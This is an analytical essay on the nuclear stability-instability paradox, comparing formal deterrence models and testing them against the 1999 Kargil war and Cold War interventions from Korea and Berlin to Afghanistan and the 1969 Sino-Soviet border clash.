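Powell assumes that using more force always increases the danger. In *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, by contrast, the danger grows with the length of the war, so a state that expects to fight can reduce that danger by making the contest more one-sided and therefore shorter. A strong state may send more troops than it would have sent in a world without nuclear weapons. A state that planned only a small effort may send even fewer, which looks like the restraint that Powell predicts.

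Besides Hungary in 1956, Schram offers Kashmir in 2019 as an example of the first response. India revoked the autonomy of the territory it governed there, sent in 40,000 to 45,000 additional soldiers and police, cut off mobile and internet communications and imposed long curfews. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, threatened a confrontation but asked critics in parliament whether they wanted him to go to war. The example is suggestive at best, because Schram had no access to the Indian government's deliberations and India could have sent the same forces to prevent unrest among Kashmiris.

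The model also produces a version of Kapur's result. To deter an attack, the defender needs a good enough chance of winning to satisfy two conditions: it must prefer fighting to yielding, and the challenger must prefer staying at home to fighting. The minimum chances are:

- **for the defender to fight:** 1 − αvD / (cD + nND)
- **for the challenger to stay at home:** αvC / (cC + nNC)

Again, n is the nuclear accident rate, and α sets how quickly wars end by conventional means. The value of the prize is v, the cost of conventional fighting per unit of time is c, and the harm from a nuclear exchange is N. D marks the defender's values and C the challenger's. As accidents become more likely, the first minimum rises and the second falls. The table uses values that Schram chose to draw a graph (α = 0.1, vD = 18, cD = 2, ND = 40, cC = 1.5 and NC = 60) and an invented value of 6 for vC. These are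 not estimates for any real conflict.

| Accident rate (n) | Minimum for the defender to fight | Minimum for the challenger to stay at home | Needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 29% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 15% | 50% |
| 0.08 | 65% | 10% | 65% |

A defender with a 45% chance of winning deters the challenger when n is 0 or 0.01. When n is 0.04, the defender would no longer fight, so the challenger can take the prize. A small increase in danger made deterrence easier, but a larger one made it harder. In this example, the harm a nuclear exchange would do to the defender is only about twice the value of the prize. If the exchange were more harmful, the defender would become unwilling to fight at a much lower accident rate.

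Unlike Kapur's account, Schram's model has no upper limit on the danger a challenger will accept, because a seizure carries no nuclear risk if the defender does not resist. They also differ on when danger helps the challenger. Kapur looks mainly at which side is militarily weaker, while Schram expects nuclear danger to weaken deterrence when neither side values the prize much and to strengthen it when both value it highly, as NATO and the Soviet Union valued West Germany.

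The two approaches may therefore conflict when applied to South Asia. Schram's rule of thumb implies that nuclear danger should help India deter an attack, because Kashmir matters greatly to both governments. Kapur's reasoning implies that it helps Pakistan attack. The disagreement shrinks if only a few mountain ridges are immediately at stake, since they matter less than Kashmir as a whole. But then the answer depends on whether leaders think they are fighting over the ridges or over Kashmir, which neither theory can predict.

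In an extension of Schram's model, the defender can also choose the level of nuclear danger. The defender raises it when willing to fight and needing to frighten the challenger, but lowers it when the challenger doubts that the defender will fight at all. This result broadly supports Kapur's view that NATO's remedy could backfire elsewhere.

Only the defender can build up its forces in Schram's main model, and some results can fail if the challenger can too. The conclusion about fast, forceful action also depends on a shorter war being safer. The appendix shows that if more force always brings more nuclear risk, this conclusion no longer holds, though the other main results still do. A huge opening offensive might end a war quickly but frighten the other side more in its first few hours than weeks of smaller battles would.

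### When each version should apply

In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald classify crises by the source of the danger. They ask whether either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders recognise it. This incentive can come from a vulnerable arsenal, or from a strategy that uses nuclear threats to make up for a weak army. They also ask how well leaders can control escalation. Leaders have more control when they have firm authority over the weapons, both sides understand the red lines, the fighting stays away from nuclear forces and the governments can communicate.

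| Type of crisis | Incentive for first use | Control | What mainly decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Low | High | Non-nuclear factors, such as conventional strength | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | High | High | Conventional strength, then the nuclear balance if the crisis nears nuclear use | Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Low | Low | Resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
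| Firestorm | High | Low | The nuclear balance | A possible US-North Korean crisis |

Bell and Macdonald's categories help separate the two versions of the paradox, although they did not design them for that purpose. The low-risk version fits stability-instability crises, where a strong challenger can use conventional force with little fear of nuclear war. Kapur's argument fits staircase crises, because the defender fears that a losing rival will deliberately use nuclear weapons. In a brinkmanship crisis, the defender may hold back because it fears losing control, which is the danger in Schram's model. A firestorm crisis is probably beyond Kapur's upper limit, since either kind of escalation could come early, and Bell and Macdonald expect leaders to enter one only for absolutely vital interests.

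The type of crisis alone doesn't predict who will attack, because that also depends on which side is stronger and whether the defender can back down. In a brinkmanship crisis, for example, the danger of escalation should restrain a strong challenger if the defender is committed to fight, but it may help a weak challenger if the defender can back down.

Bell and Macdonald expect leaders to enter stability-instability crises most readily, because these carry the least nuclear risk. Under the high-risk version, weak challengers should instead prefer crises with more nuclear danger, because they would face full conventional retaliation in a stability-instability crisis. If so, the weaker side should start a larger share of staircase and brinkmanship crises than of stability-instability crises. Researchers could test this by counting how often the conventionally weaker side started each type,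 though there are few crises to count.

Fear of escalation can encourage a weak state to attack, but it may not help that state win. Conventional strength can still decide a staircase crisis that stays well below the nuclear threshold, and Bell and Macdonald suggest that Pakistan might have been less willing to provoke the Kargil war had it known this. The defender's response also affects what kind of crisis it is in. A local response keeps the fighting away from the challenger's nuclear forces and makes escalation easier to control. Full retaliation could endanger those forces and turn a staircase crisis into a firestorm, and that risk protects the weak challenger.

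## Did nuclear weapons cause the Kargil war of 1999?

In early 1999, Pakistan seized a line of Indian mountain posts near the town of Kargil, in Kashmir. India, the larger and stronger country, fought for about two months to get them back. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. Most writers on the paradox in South Asia discuss this war, partly because there have been so few wars between nuclear-armed states. Wise, in *Brinksmanship in the Kargil Heights*, a Leiden University thesis, counts it as one of only two direct conventional wars between such states, along with the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969.

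### From the tests to the withdrawal

India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since 1947, when its ruler joined it to India. Pakistan's founders wanted a homeland for South Asia's Muslims, and its governments never accepted the loss of a territory with a Muslim majority. A de facto border, the Line of Control, separates the Indian and Pakistani parts. From the late 1980s, both countries could probably have assembled nuclear weapons at short notice. They kept this capability ambiguous until May 1998, when India conducted five nuclear tests and Pakistan responded with six.

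On 21 February 1999, Prime Ministers Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan signed the Lahore Declaration, which promised policies to prevent nuclear and conventional conflict. According to Ganguly's 2008 article *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, the Indian government believed relations were improving and lowered its alert level along the border.

By then, Pakistani troops were moving into Indian territory. Both armies normally left their highest posts in winter, and Pakistani soldiers in civilian clothes took over the empty Indian ones. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* reports that they took a strip about 150 kilometres long and 8 to 12 kilometres deep. From the heights they could threaten the road from Kargil to Leh, which supplied Indian forces farther north.

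Two shepherds reported armed men on 3 May. An Indian patrol went to check and disappeared. Indian commanders first thought they faced about 100 intruders, then 800, then many more. Pakistan said the men were Kashmiri mujahideen, but they belonged to its army's Northern Light Infantry, with some civilian insurgents in support. Vajpayee telephoned Sharif and told him India knew this. He suggested that Sharif blame the military and offered to let the intruders leave safely, but Sharif continued to say they were mujahideen.

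India's first assaults failed with heavy casualties because its infantry was climbing towards machine guns and artillery, mostly at altitudes above 15,000 feet. On 25 May, the cabinet's security committee agreed to use air power on condition that no aircraft crossed the Line of Control, and the first strikes came the next day. India increased its force in the sector from fewer than 10 infantry battalions in May to more than 50 by late July, and moved ships into the northern Arabian Sea to contain Pakistan's navy in Karachi. By 20 June, India had retaken the important Batalik area and was clearly winning.

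Sharif flew to Washington on 4 July. President Clinton told him to withdraw unconditionally and offered little more than a promise to take a personal interest in talks between the two countries. Sharif announced the withdrawal on 12 July, and on 26 July the Indian military declared the line restored. The fighting had caused more than 1,000 battle deaths, the usual threshold for calling a conflict a war. Pakistan had lost hundreds of soldiers and gained no territory, and in October its army overthrew Sharif.

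Nuclear weapons could have influenced Pakistan's decision to cross the Line of Control, India's decision not to cross it, or both. Each decision needs its own evidence, since India could have feared Pakistan's bomb even if the Pakistani planners had never considered it.

### Why did Pakistan attack?

The Kargil Review Committee, which the Indian government appointed after the war, said that the 1998 tests had possibly left room for a major conventional war, but only up to a certain threshold, and that Pakistan had exploited that margin. Kapur quotes similar judgments from two scholars. Waltz thought that nuclear weapons "tempt countries to fight small wars", and Ganguly, in an earlier book, wrote that Kargil "conformed closely" to what the paradox would lead us to expect.

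These statements fit the high-risk version as well as the low-risk one they seem to describe, and Ganguly himself stressed the fear of escalation. The low-risk version alone is also hard to reconcile with Pakistan's military weakness, since generals who ruled out nuclear escalation should have worried about facing the whole Indian army.

Kapur's evidence for the high-risk version comes mainly from two 2004 interviews. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, said Pakistani leaders had believed their nuclear capability would keep India from starting a conventional war. She said that in 1989, during her first term, this belief "may have led to the conclusion" that a low-scale insurgency could draw attention to Kashmir, and that top army officers were convinced India could not retaliate with a conventional war.

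Bhutto's statement is direct testimony that a weak state's leaders expected nuclear danger to protect them while they supported violence. But it concerns the insurgency that began around 1989. She was not in office in 1999, and she said only that this belief "may have" led to even the earlier decision.

The other interview, with Jalil Jilani, does concern Kargil. Jilani, who was responsible for South Asia at Pakistan's foreign ministry, said that Pakistan had felt "much less threatened" since acquiring an overt nuclear capability, and that at Kargil there were "limits as to what India could do in response". He added that a conventional conflict could always get out of hand, which deterred India and gave other countries a stake in peace. This is very close to Kapur's whole theory. But Jilani was a diplomat speaking five years after the event, and Kapur doesn't place him among the planners.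 General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, had kept the details to a small circle. If Jilani was outside it, he might have been describing a justification that came later.

Feroz Khan, Peter Lavoy and Christopher Clary studied the planning in detail and reached a different conclusion. In the passage that Wise quotes, they write that the previous summer's nuclear demonstration did not directly embolden the planners, who "still acted as if they lived in a prenuclear, conventional world". If so, neither version explains the attack, because both require a challenger that takes account of nuclear risk. Wise doesn't take a side because the planning was so secret. The word "directly" also leaves some room for doubt. After a decade with a nuclear capability, a general might have assumed, without ever discussing why, that India wouldn't invade.

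Pakistan had also tried to take Kashmir by force in 1947 and 1965, before either country had the bomb. In 1965, as in 1999, it sent in soldiers disguised as locals. A rough calculation shows that the date of the Kargil war is weak evidence on whether nuclear weapons caused it. Pakistan made two attempts in the 41 years from 1947 to 1988, or about one every 20 years. If nuclear weapons made no difference and attempts came at random at that rate, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one more in the 11 years from 1988 to 1999.

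The 1965 war also offers an argument for a nuclear explanation. India responded then by invading Pakistani Punjab within a week and reaching the outskirts of Lahore. Pakistani planners who remembered this would have needed a reason to expect a milder response in 1999, and the bomb is an obvious candidate. But they may not have learned much from 1965. Kapur accepts that the Pakistani army's organizational biases led it to put tactical advantage ahead of strategy and to ignore lessons from past conflicts. He thinks these failings add to the nuclear explanation, but they could replace part of it.

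Pakistan had other motives for wanting those particular heights, so the bomb explains, at most, why the operation looked safe. India had occupied the Siachen Glacier, a disputed area to the north, in 1984, and Ganguly writes that Pakistan's army hoped to cut the main supply route to the Indian troops there. The insurgency in Kashmir was also weakening, and international interest in it was fading. Musharraf writes in his memoir that the army was acting defensively, plugging gaps in the line against Indian incursions. Ganguly calls that account self-exculpatory and disingenuous.

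It is harder to tell whether Pakistan's hope for outside mediation depended on nuclear weapons. Open's *Kargil and Clinton* quotes Clinton's recollection that Sharif wanted him to help settle the crisis and mediate over Kashmir itself. Kapur connects this hope to the bomb. But Pakistan had long wanted outsiders to take up the dispute. The Pakistani editor Ejaz Haider told Kapur that the leadership simply believed the world would see the justice of its position. Leaders who believed that could have expected help even without any nuclear danger.

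The empty posts gave Pakistan its opportunity, but armies had left them empty in other winters too, so something else must explain why Pakistan acted in 1998–99. Possible explanations include the nuclear tests, the decline of the insurgency, and Musharraf's appointment as army chief in October 1998.

Pakistan may never have decided to fight a war of this size. Shaukat Qadir, a Pakistani writer who knew people involved in the planning, thought that the operation grew as soldiers crept forward and found more unoccupied heights. Ganguly concludes that Sharif, the prime minister, had some inkling of the plan but may not have understood its scope. Both versions of the paradox assume that somebody compared the gains from a limited war with its dangers. At Kargil, the soldiers may have enlarged the war without making that comparison, and Sharif may not have known enough to make it.

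The case that nuclear weapons caused the attack is therefore plausible but weak. The best evidence for it is one official's later explanation, and the most detailed study of the planning suggests otherwise. A nuclear capability probably made it easier for Pakistan's leaders to believe that they could get away with supporting the insurgency in Kashmir, but Ganguly doubts that it caused even this earlier risk-taking. At about the time that Pakistan's nuclear programme matured, the end of the Soviet war in Afghanistan freed military resources for use in Kashmir, and an uprising there gave Pakistan something to support.

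### Why did India stay on its own side?

India's restraint made the war harder to win. India sent its infantry to attack well-defended peaks from below when it could have opened another front on easier ground. Its pilots had to approach small, hidden targets without crossing the Line of Control, which left them more exposed to ground fire.

Ganguly compares this with 1965. India then had an untested prime minister, an army still recovering from its defeat by China in 1962, and good reason to worry that China might open a second front. Pakistan had more sophisticated American aircraft. India still expanded the war almost immediately. In 1999, it had a confident government, a much stronger military and two strike corps ready in Punjab, but it kept the fighting to the Kargil region. Ganguly argues that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were the main reason for the difference.

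The comparison is useful but imperfect. India had a more urgent reason to strike elsewhere in 1965, because Pakistani tanks had also attacked towards Akhnoor, threatening to cut off Indian forces in Kashmir from the rest of the country. In 1999, India could reasonably hope to recover the heights by fighting for them.

Ganguly admits that no public statement proves his case beyond dispute, and he reaches his conclusion partly by eliminating other explanations. One is American pressure, which he considers insufficient because the war continued after American efforts to end it. The timing supports him on India's first decision, because Washington did not start formally protesting to both governments until 24 May, and by the next day India had ordered its aircraft to stay on its side of the line. But American pressure could still have discouraged India from changing its mind in June.

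He also rejects concern for world opinion as an explanation, because India's government had defied it by testing nuclear weapons in 1998, faced an angry public and an approaching election, and had few qualms about using force. This is the weakest part of his argument, since a government under sanctions for its nuclear tests might have been especially keen to repair its reputation.

General Ved Prakash Malik, India's army chief during the war, supports this alternative. He told Kapur that India had stayed on its side mainly because its political leaders wanted to make their case to the world and win international support. Wise also reports the five reasons that Malik gave in an article ten years after the war:

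- India's leaders were slow to realise how far relations had deteriorated since Lahore.
- Their intelligence was poor.
- They wanted to keep international opinion on their side.
- As leaders of a nuclear power, they felt a need to show greater responsibility and restraint.
- They wanted to avoid outside intervention, and a ceasefire, while Pakistani troops still held Indian territory.

The list does not include fear of a Pakistani nuclear attack. Brookings' *20 years after Kargil* reports that speakers on a 2019 panel, including Malik, agreed that restraint had hurt India operationally but had repaired its image after the nuclear tests. Their agreement twenty years later doesn't prove that India's leaders sought this benefit at the time. A retired general may also prefer to remember a diplomatic success rather than fear of the enemy's nuclear weapons.

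Other testimony does point to that fear. Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser in 1999, told the political scientist Vipin Narang that the government had been "95 percent sure" it wouldn't need to cross the line, but that doing so would have risked the use of nuclear weapons. Kapur, who also cites his interview with Malik, concludes that India was cautious at least partly because it worried about a Pakistani nuclear response. That is compatible with Malik's statement that world opinion was the main reason.

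An apparent nuclear threat from Pakistan probably mattered less than the underlying danger. On 31 May, Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmed, said that his country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territorial integrity. But India had imposed the limit on its aircraft nearly a week earlier, and on 18 May India's air force chief had opposed air strikes partly because they could enlarge the conflict. Indian leaders were therefore worried about escalation before the threat, though a larger conflict would not necessarily have been nuclear.

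Ganguly and Malik may disagree less than they appear to. Malik wanted India to look like a responsible nuclear power, and other governments were watching closely because both sides had the bomb. Nuclear weapons could therefore have restrained India through concern for its reputation as well as through fear.

The difference between these two kinds of restraint matters to a challenger, though. Pakistan may be able to keep what it has seized if India is holding back out of fear of nuclear war, but restraint meant to win international support helps India isolate Pakistan. At Kargil, other governments turned against Pakistan, which surprised its leaders, and India recovered the heights without crossing the Line of Control. On this evidence, nuclear fear contributed to India's restraint, but Ganguly goes too far in calling it the principal cause.

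Mishra's 95% also shows that India's restraint never faced a severe test. In early June, it was very uncertain whether India could clear the heights before winter. If the assaults had kept failing, the government might have crossed the Line of Control despite the risk. Forgoing a dangerous step that seems unnecessary is weaker evidence of deterrence than accepting defeat rather than take it.

### Watterson's two models

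In 2017, Christopher Watterson used Kargil to compare two interpretations of the paradox, which broadly match the low-risk and high-risk versions. In his "red line" model, states feel free to fight as long as neither threatens the other's core interests, usually its territorial integrity and political independence. Military strength then decides who wins. In the "brinksmanship" model, the side with greater resolve wins.

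We can test the models on Kargil by looking at how much danger leaders perceived and whether strength or resolve decided the war. Watterson concludes that the two models are incompatible, and he favours the red-line model.

The outcome is mostly consistent with that choice. India won back the most important ground with artillery, aircraft and reinforcements, and it was already winning when Sharif went to Washington. Pakistan gave its posts no air support and too few reinforcements to hold them. That could reflect weaker resolve, but a simpler explanation is that Pakistan could hardly have sent its air force to help men it was describing as Kashmiri mujahideen.

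Watterson's definition of the red line also avoids a problem with Rajesh Basrur's, which places the line between conventional war and smaller conflicts such as support for insurgents. Basrur can keep Kargil below that line only because Pakistan could deny its role, but Wise points out that India did not escalate when it discovered that the intruders were soldiers. If the line depends on core interests, as in Watterson's definition, a fight over some remote ridges can stay below it whoever is fighting.

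India's restraint is the main problem for the red-line model. Crossing the Line of Control at a few points would not have threatened Pakistan's survival, so under the model India should have felt free to do it. Watterson answers that military and diplomatic concerns held India back, more than any fear of escalation. Wise replies that the model then cannot explain the restraint without adding non-nuclear causes.

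That reply doesn't refute the theory, because a theory about nuclear weapons doesn't have to explain every decision in a war. Mishra's testimony is stronger evidence against it. He thought that crossing the Line of Control would have risked nuclear use, although it was a much smaller step than threatening Pakistan's existence. If other members of the government agreed, India's leaders did not see a clear nuclear threshold with a wide range of safe military action below it.

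Malik's own view combines parts of both models. A government can believe that a small war is possible and still fear each step that might make it larger. The Wire's *Kargil @ 25* quotes Malik as saying "space below the threshold was available, but it had to be exploited carefully". Neither side had defined the limits of that space, which could vary by sector.

The models therefore probably do not exclude each other as completely as Watterson suggests. The two governments could have perceived different risks, and the same government could have thought one action safe and another dangerous. Pakistan evidently did not expect its first move to start a nuclear war, while at least some Indian leaders thought that a wider response might. Kapur's theory requires this combination. It also requires Pakistan to have counted on India's fear, and there is still little evidence that it did.

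### The optimists' reply

Waltz and others who believe that nuclear weapons make war less likely see Kargil as a success for deterrence. Waltz thought it obvious that the presence of nuclear weapons "prevented escalation". Gerchicoff, writing in the Journal of Defence Studies, also finds that nuclear weapons led to caution during the war. In a wider review of the region's crises, Sood (2026) argues that leaders on both sides have been more restrained in their nuclear rhetoric and actions than most people recognise.

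The war stayed small, and nuclear danger probably helped. But India and Pakistan had also limited their earlier wars. Ganguly notes that in those wars they generally fought for limited aims, lacked firepower and observed informal agreements against excessive force. The difference in 1999 was that India kept the war to one region, which it had not done in 1965. That doesn't mean a war without nuclear weapons would have been unlimited.

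Wise agrees that nuclear deterrence encouraged restraint but argues that luck may have mattered too. He examines chance events that could have changed the war's course, including the unseasonal opening of the Zoji La, a mountain pass, and the timing of India's capture of Tiger Hill. Just before Clinton met Sharif, American intelligence told him that Pakistan might be preparing its nuclear forces for deployment. An Indian journalist, Raj Chengappa, reported that India had put its nuclear forces on alert. Khan disputes the first report and the historian Timothy Hoyt disputes the second, and no corroborating evidence has emerged for either. If either report is true, the war came closer to disaster than its small size suggests.

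Whether nuclear weapons deserve credit for limiting the war also depends on why Pakistan attacked. If it would have attacked without them, they may have prevented a repeat of the 1965 war, and the optimists are right about their overall effect. But if Pakistan attacked only because it had them, they limited a war that would not otherwise have happened. The evidence about Pakistan's decision is so poor that we can't tell from Kargil whether nuclear weapons made the region safer or more dangerous.

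The war disproves the strongest form of nuclear optimism, which holds that nuclear-armed states never fight each other directly. It also shows that a defender can respond forcefully without expanding a war, and that a challenger can badly misjudge how other countries will react. But one war can't show that nuclear weapons make such wars more common. Even explaining why this war began probably requires records of what Musharraf and a few other officers said to each other before the troops crossed the Line of Control.

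## Did mutual deterrence encourage Soviet-era proxy wars?

Kargil was one war, and the most important evidence about how it began is still missing. The Cold War lasted four decades, during which the nuclear balance changed greatly, and historians can now read some of what its leaders said in private. If more secure arsenals increase lower-level conflict, the United States and the Soviet Union should have taken more risks outside Europe and their own territory once neither could hope to disarm the other.

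Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, dates that change to the late 1960s, when the superpowers had roughly equal arsenals and both had weapons that could survive an attack. American missile submarines had been on patrol since 1960, but comparable Soviet submarines came only towards the end of the decade. Snyder's argument supports the later date because it requires both sides to have secure forces and to know it. An earlier date is still defensible, because Soviet bombers and missiles could already have destroyed some American cities around 1960. For the claim that merely acquiring nuclear weapons increases lower-level conflict, the starting point is August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

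| Conflict | Nuclear balance | What the superpowers did |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1948–49 and 1958–62 | American monopoly, then a large American lead | Blockade, threats and troop movements, but no war |
| Korea, 1950–53 | Large American lead | American forces fought openly, Soviet pilots secretly |
| Hungary, 1956 | Large American lead | Soviet army crushed a revolution |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | American lead, then parity | American forces fought, and the Soviet Union armed the North |
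| Angola, from 1975 | Parity | Soviet arms and Cuban troops against factions with covert American aid |
| Ethiopia, 1977–78 | Parity | Soviet arms and advisers, with Cuban troops |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Parity | Soviet army fought rebels with covert American aid |

### Korea and Berlin

In March 1949, North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin for permission to invade the South. *Should We Fear This?* (Weathersby, 2002) quotes the Soviet record of their conversation. Stalin refused because the North's army was not strong enough, American troops were still in the South, and breaking the agreement on the 38th parallel, which divided the two Koreas, would give the Americans more reason to intervene. Soon afterwards, he wrongly expected the South to attack and ordered his officials to dismantle a Soviet naval base in the North to help keep the Soviet Union out of any war.

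In 1950 Stalin agreed to Kim's invasion of South Korea. American troops had left Korea, and the Communists had won in China and signed an alliance with Moscow. According to the Soviet record of his talks with Kim that April, Stalin also thought the new Soviet atomic bomb had made the United States even less inclined to intervene. This is good evidence for the claim about acquisition, since Stalin had refused to approve an invasion before the first Soviet test and gave the bomb as one of his reasons for changing his mind. It doesn't support the claim about secure arsenals, because the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs and no dependable way to drop them on the United States.

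Stalin misjudged the Americans, who intervened within days. By October 1950 the North was close to collapse, and only Chinese troops could save Kim. But if the United States then declared war on China, Stalin's treaty with Beijing could oblige him to fight. President Truman instead kept the war inside Korea, which surprised Stalin. Weathersby writes that for the last two years of Stalin's life, he was happy to keep the "safely contained war going". He was behaving as the paradox predicts, but he had learned from Truman's restraint that the war was safe, and the nuclear arsenals had little to do with it.

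Meanwhile, Soviet and American pilots were killing each other over North Korea. From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew MiG-15s with North Korean or Chinese markings and had orders to use only Korean phrases on the radio. Americans heard them speaking Russian anyway, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Soviet Pilots over MiG Alley*. In an interview with American RadioWorks, Weathersby said the pilots also wore Chinese uniforms and could not fly over territory held by United Nations forces, where a crash might expose them. The operation was large. The Wilson Center's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953), a translated Soviet document, lists losses of 110 pilots and 319 aircraft and claims 1,097 enemy aircraft, which is almost certainly inflated.

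The American government knew about the Soviet intervention and kept it secret for about half a century, according to Lawfare's review of Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*. Carson argues that both governments kept quiet because they feared escalation. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* summarises his argument that secrecy hid the fighting from publics and officials who might have demanded a larger war, and that it could also signal to the other side that the intervention would stay limited. A wish for deniability could explain Soviet secrecy, but not why the United States protected it. The United States feared a wider war even though, in these years, it could have devastated the Soviet Union while suffering far less in return.

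Soviet pressure on Berlin also began under American superiority. The Western powers held the western half of the city, deep inside Soviet-controlled territory, and in 1948 Stalin cut its road and rail links. He had no atomic bomb, and his forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city. Ten years later, Khrushchev gave the West six months to leave. He was promoting "peaceful coexistence" at the time, which *Confronting Another Axis* (2024) describes as a prelude to heightened confrontation. He publicly rejected general war while pressing harder by means short of it, and he argued that the West would not risk nuclear war over Berlin.

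Khrushchev's words fit the low-risk version, but his position did not, because he had few missiles that could reach the United States and exaggerated their number to hide this. He let his deadlines pass, and the Berlin Wall, which went up in August 1961, closed off his own side of the city without touching the Western garrisons. After the Cuban crisis a year later, the superpowers mostly avoided such confrontations, although American forces went on nuclear alert during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Direct confrontations became rarer as the arsenals became more secure, the opposite of what the claim about security predicts.

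### From Vietnam to Afghanistan

The claim does better if we look only at distant interventions. Even here, American and Soviet behaviour moved in different directions.

The United States sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965, several years before parity. President Johnson's government remembered that China had entered the Korean War as American forces approached its border, and it ruled out invading North Vietnam. The Soviet Union quietly sent crews to help with the North's air defences. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* suggests that fear of escalation may also help explain why the United States didn't use tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons for battlefield use). Using them would have raised the risk of a wider nuclear exchange, perhaps so much that Washington would no longer have been willing to fight. If so, a war of this size was possible only because both sides kept the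 nuclear danger low, as the low-risk version requires.

After the superpowers reached nuclear parity, the United States intervened less. It withdrew from Vietnam in 1973, and in the winter of 1975–76 Congress cut off covert aid to US-backed factions in Angola. Vietnam had made Americans wary of distant wars, and a more secure nuclear balance did not change that. Large-scale American support for rebels resumed in the 1980s under President Reagan, when the nuclear balance was much the same as in 1975.

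Soviet behaviour is closer to the paradox's prediction. When Angola became independent from Portugal in November 1975, three movements were fighting for control. Cuba, largely on its own initiative, sent troops to help the Marxist one, and the Soviet Union provided weapons and later transport. In 1977 and 1978, Moscow airlifted arms to Ethiopia's new Marxist government, and thousands of Cuban soldiers helped it fight off a Somali invasion. In December 1979, the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan. Moscow had not tried anything this ambitious outside Europe in the 1950s.

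Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev came close to stating the paradox in February 1976. He told his party's congress that détente, the relaxation of tension with the West, did not abolish the laws of class struggle, meaning that peace between the superpowers could coexist with support for revolution elsewhere. But he was still wary of escalation. During the war over Ethiopia, the Carter administration asked for assurances that Ethiopian and Cuban forces would not cross into Somalia, and Moscow gave them.

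In the surviving records of Soviet deliberations over Afghanistan in 1979, ministers worry about the Afghan army, the rebels, and the damage an invasion would do to détente and arms control, but say very little about war with the United States. They may have felt safe behind a secure arsenal, or they may have thought the nuclear balance irrelevant to Afghanistan, a neighbour that Washington had never promised to defend. The United States armed the rebels covertly. Small Wars Journal (2020), in another review of Carson's book, treats this as a way to signal limited aims, like the Soviet air war in Korea.

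New Soviet capabilities and opportunities also offer a simpler explanation for the timing. Secure arsenals could have freed the Soviet Union to act in Africa only if American nuclear threats had been holding it back there, which is doubtful. When Moscow tried to help the government of the Congo in 1960, it lacked the aircraft and bases to do much. By the mid-1970s it had long-range transport aircraft, an ocean-going navy and an ally willing to send infantry. Portugal's empire collapsed in 1974–75, and a revolution overthrew Ethiopia's emperor, an American ally, in 1974. Parity, the means to intervene and the opportunities to do so all arrived within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from the order of events which mattered most.

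An essay in War on the Rocks by a historian of Soviet foreign policy offers an explanation that also covers the earlier period. Soviet leaders thought in terms of the "correlation of forces", which could include nuclear parity but also a friendly revolution or an American defeat. Stalin said in 1945 that one should defend when too weak to attack, and attack after accumulating enough power. On this view, parity made Soviet leaders bolder mainly because they felt stronger. In the paradox, the boldness comes from both sides being secure, which makes the American retreat of the 1970s hard to explain.

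### Hungary in 1956 and the Ussuri River in 1969

In Hungary, nuclear danger restrained the United States, which might otherwise have backed the rebels. The Eisenhower administration had talked of "rolling back" Soviet power in Eastern Europe, but it gave the Hungarians no military help when they rose up in October 1956. A Defense Department study by Ronald Landa, which the National Security Archive (2017) published, defends this caution partly on the grounds that Eisenhower feared setting off a nuclear war by accident. He did not try covert aid either, although the American arsenal was much stronger than the Soviet one.

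Schram believes Moscow used overwhelming force to finish before a confrontation with the West could develop. His evidence from the Soviet side is one suggestive remark in Holloway and McFarland's *The Hungarian Revolution of 1956 in the Context of the Cold War* (2006). When Khrushchev's son asked why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev answered that everything happened so quickly that possibly they did not have time.

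That shows what Khrushchev thought speed had achieved but not why he chose it, and Schram accepts that there are many reasons to end a revolution quickly. Moscow feared that the revolt would spread to other Soviet-controlled states, which would have been a reason to act quickly even without nuclear weapons. It also spent several days considering a deal with the new Hungarian government. According to a Chronicle article carried by the History News Network, the political scientist Charles Gati argues that the crackdown was not inevitable and that Moscow might have tolerated a semi-independent Hungary. Leaders whose main aim was to act before the West did would probably not have hesitated for so long.

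American restraint also has a rival explanation. *Cold War Detente and the 1956 Hungarian Revolution* describes a mutual consent between East and West that worked as an automatic rule of thumb even in the coldest years. If each side had already accepted the other's control of its half of Europe, Eisenhower did not need to weigh the nuclear risk afresh. The two explanations overlap, because fear of a general war was a good reason to accept the division in the first place.

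The 1969 border war between China and the Soviet Union is hard to reconcile with any version of the paradox. On 2 March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a tiny uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. The two armies fought there again on 15 March with much larger forces, and clashes continued for months. Gerson concludes that the paradox did not cause the conflict. Soviet reinforcements on the border and the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia had alarmed China's leader, Mao Zedong, who wanted to deter an attack by teaching Moscow a "bitter lesson". China had tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, but Gerson finds that its small arsenal made its leaders neither bolder nor more cautious when they planned the ambush.

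The archives are incomplete, and Gerson mentions at least one Russian scholar who believes China expected its bomb to prevent Soviet retaliation. If so, Zhenbao fits the high-risk version, in which a weak challenger counts on the stronger side's fear. The arsenals were far too unequal for the low-risk version. But the Soviet response does not fit the high-risk version either, because Moscow retaliated with larger forces and then hinted repeatedly that it might use nuclear weapons against China's nuclear sites.

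China ignored these hints until 27 August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking other governments how they would react to a strike. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2001) show that some American officials had also been wondering whether one was coming. China then agreed to talks, but its leaders came to fear that the aircraft bringing the Soviet negotiators might carry nuclear weapons, and Mao left Beijing. On 18 October, Lin Biao, the defence minister, put China's nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in their history. His order included a type of missile that was not yet operational.

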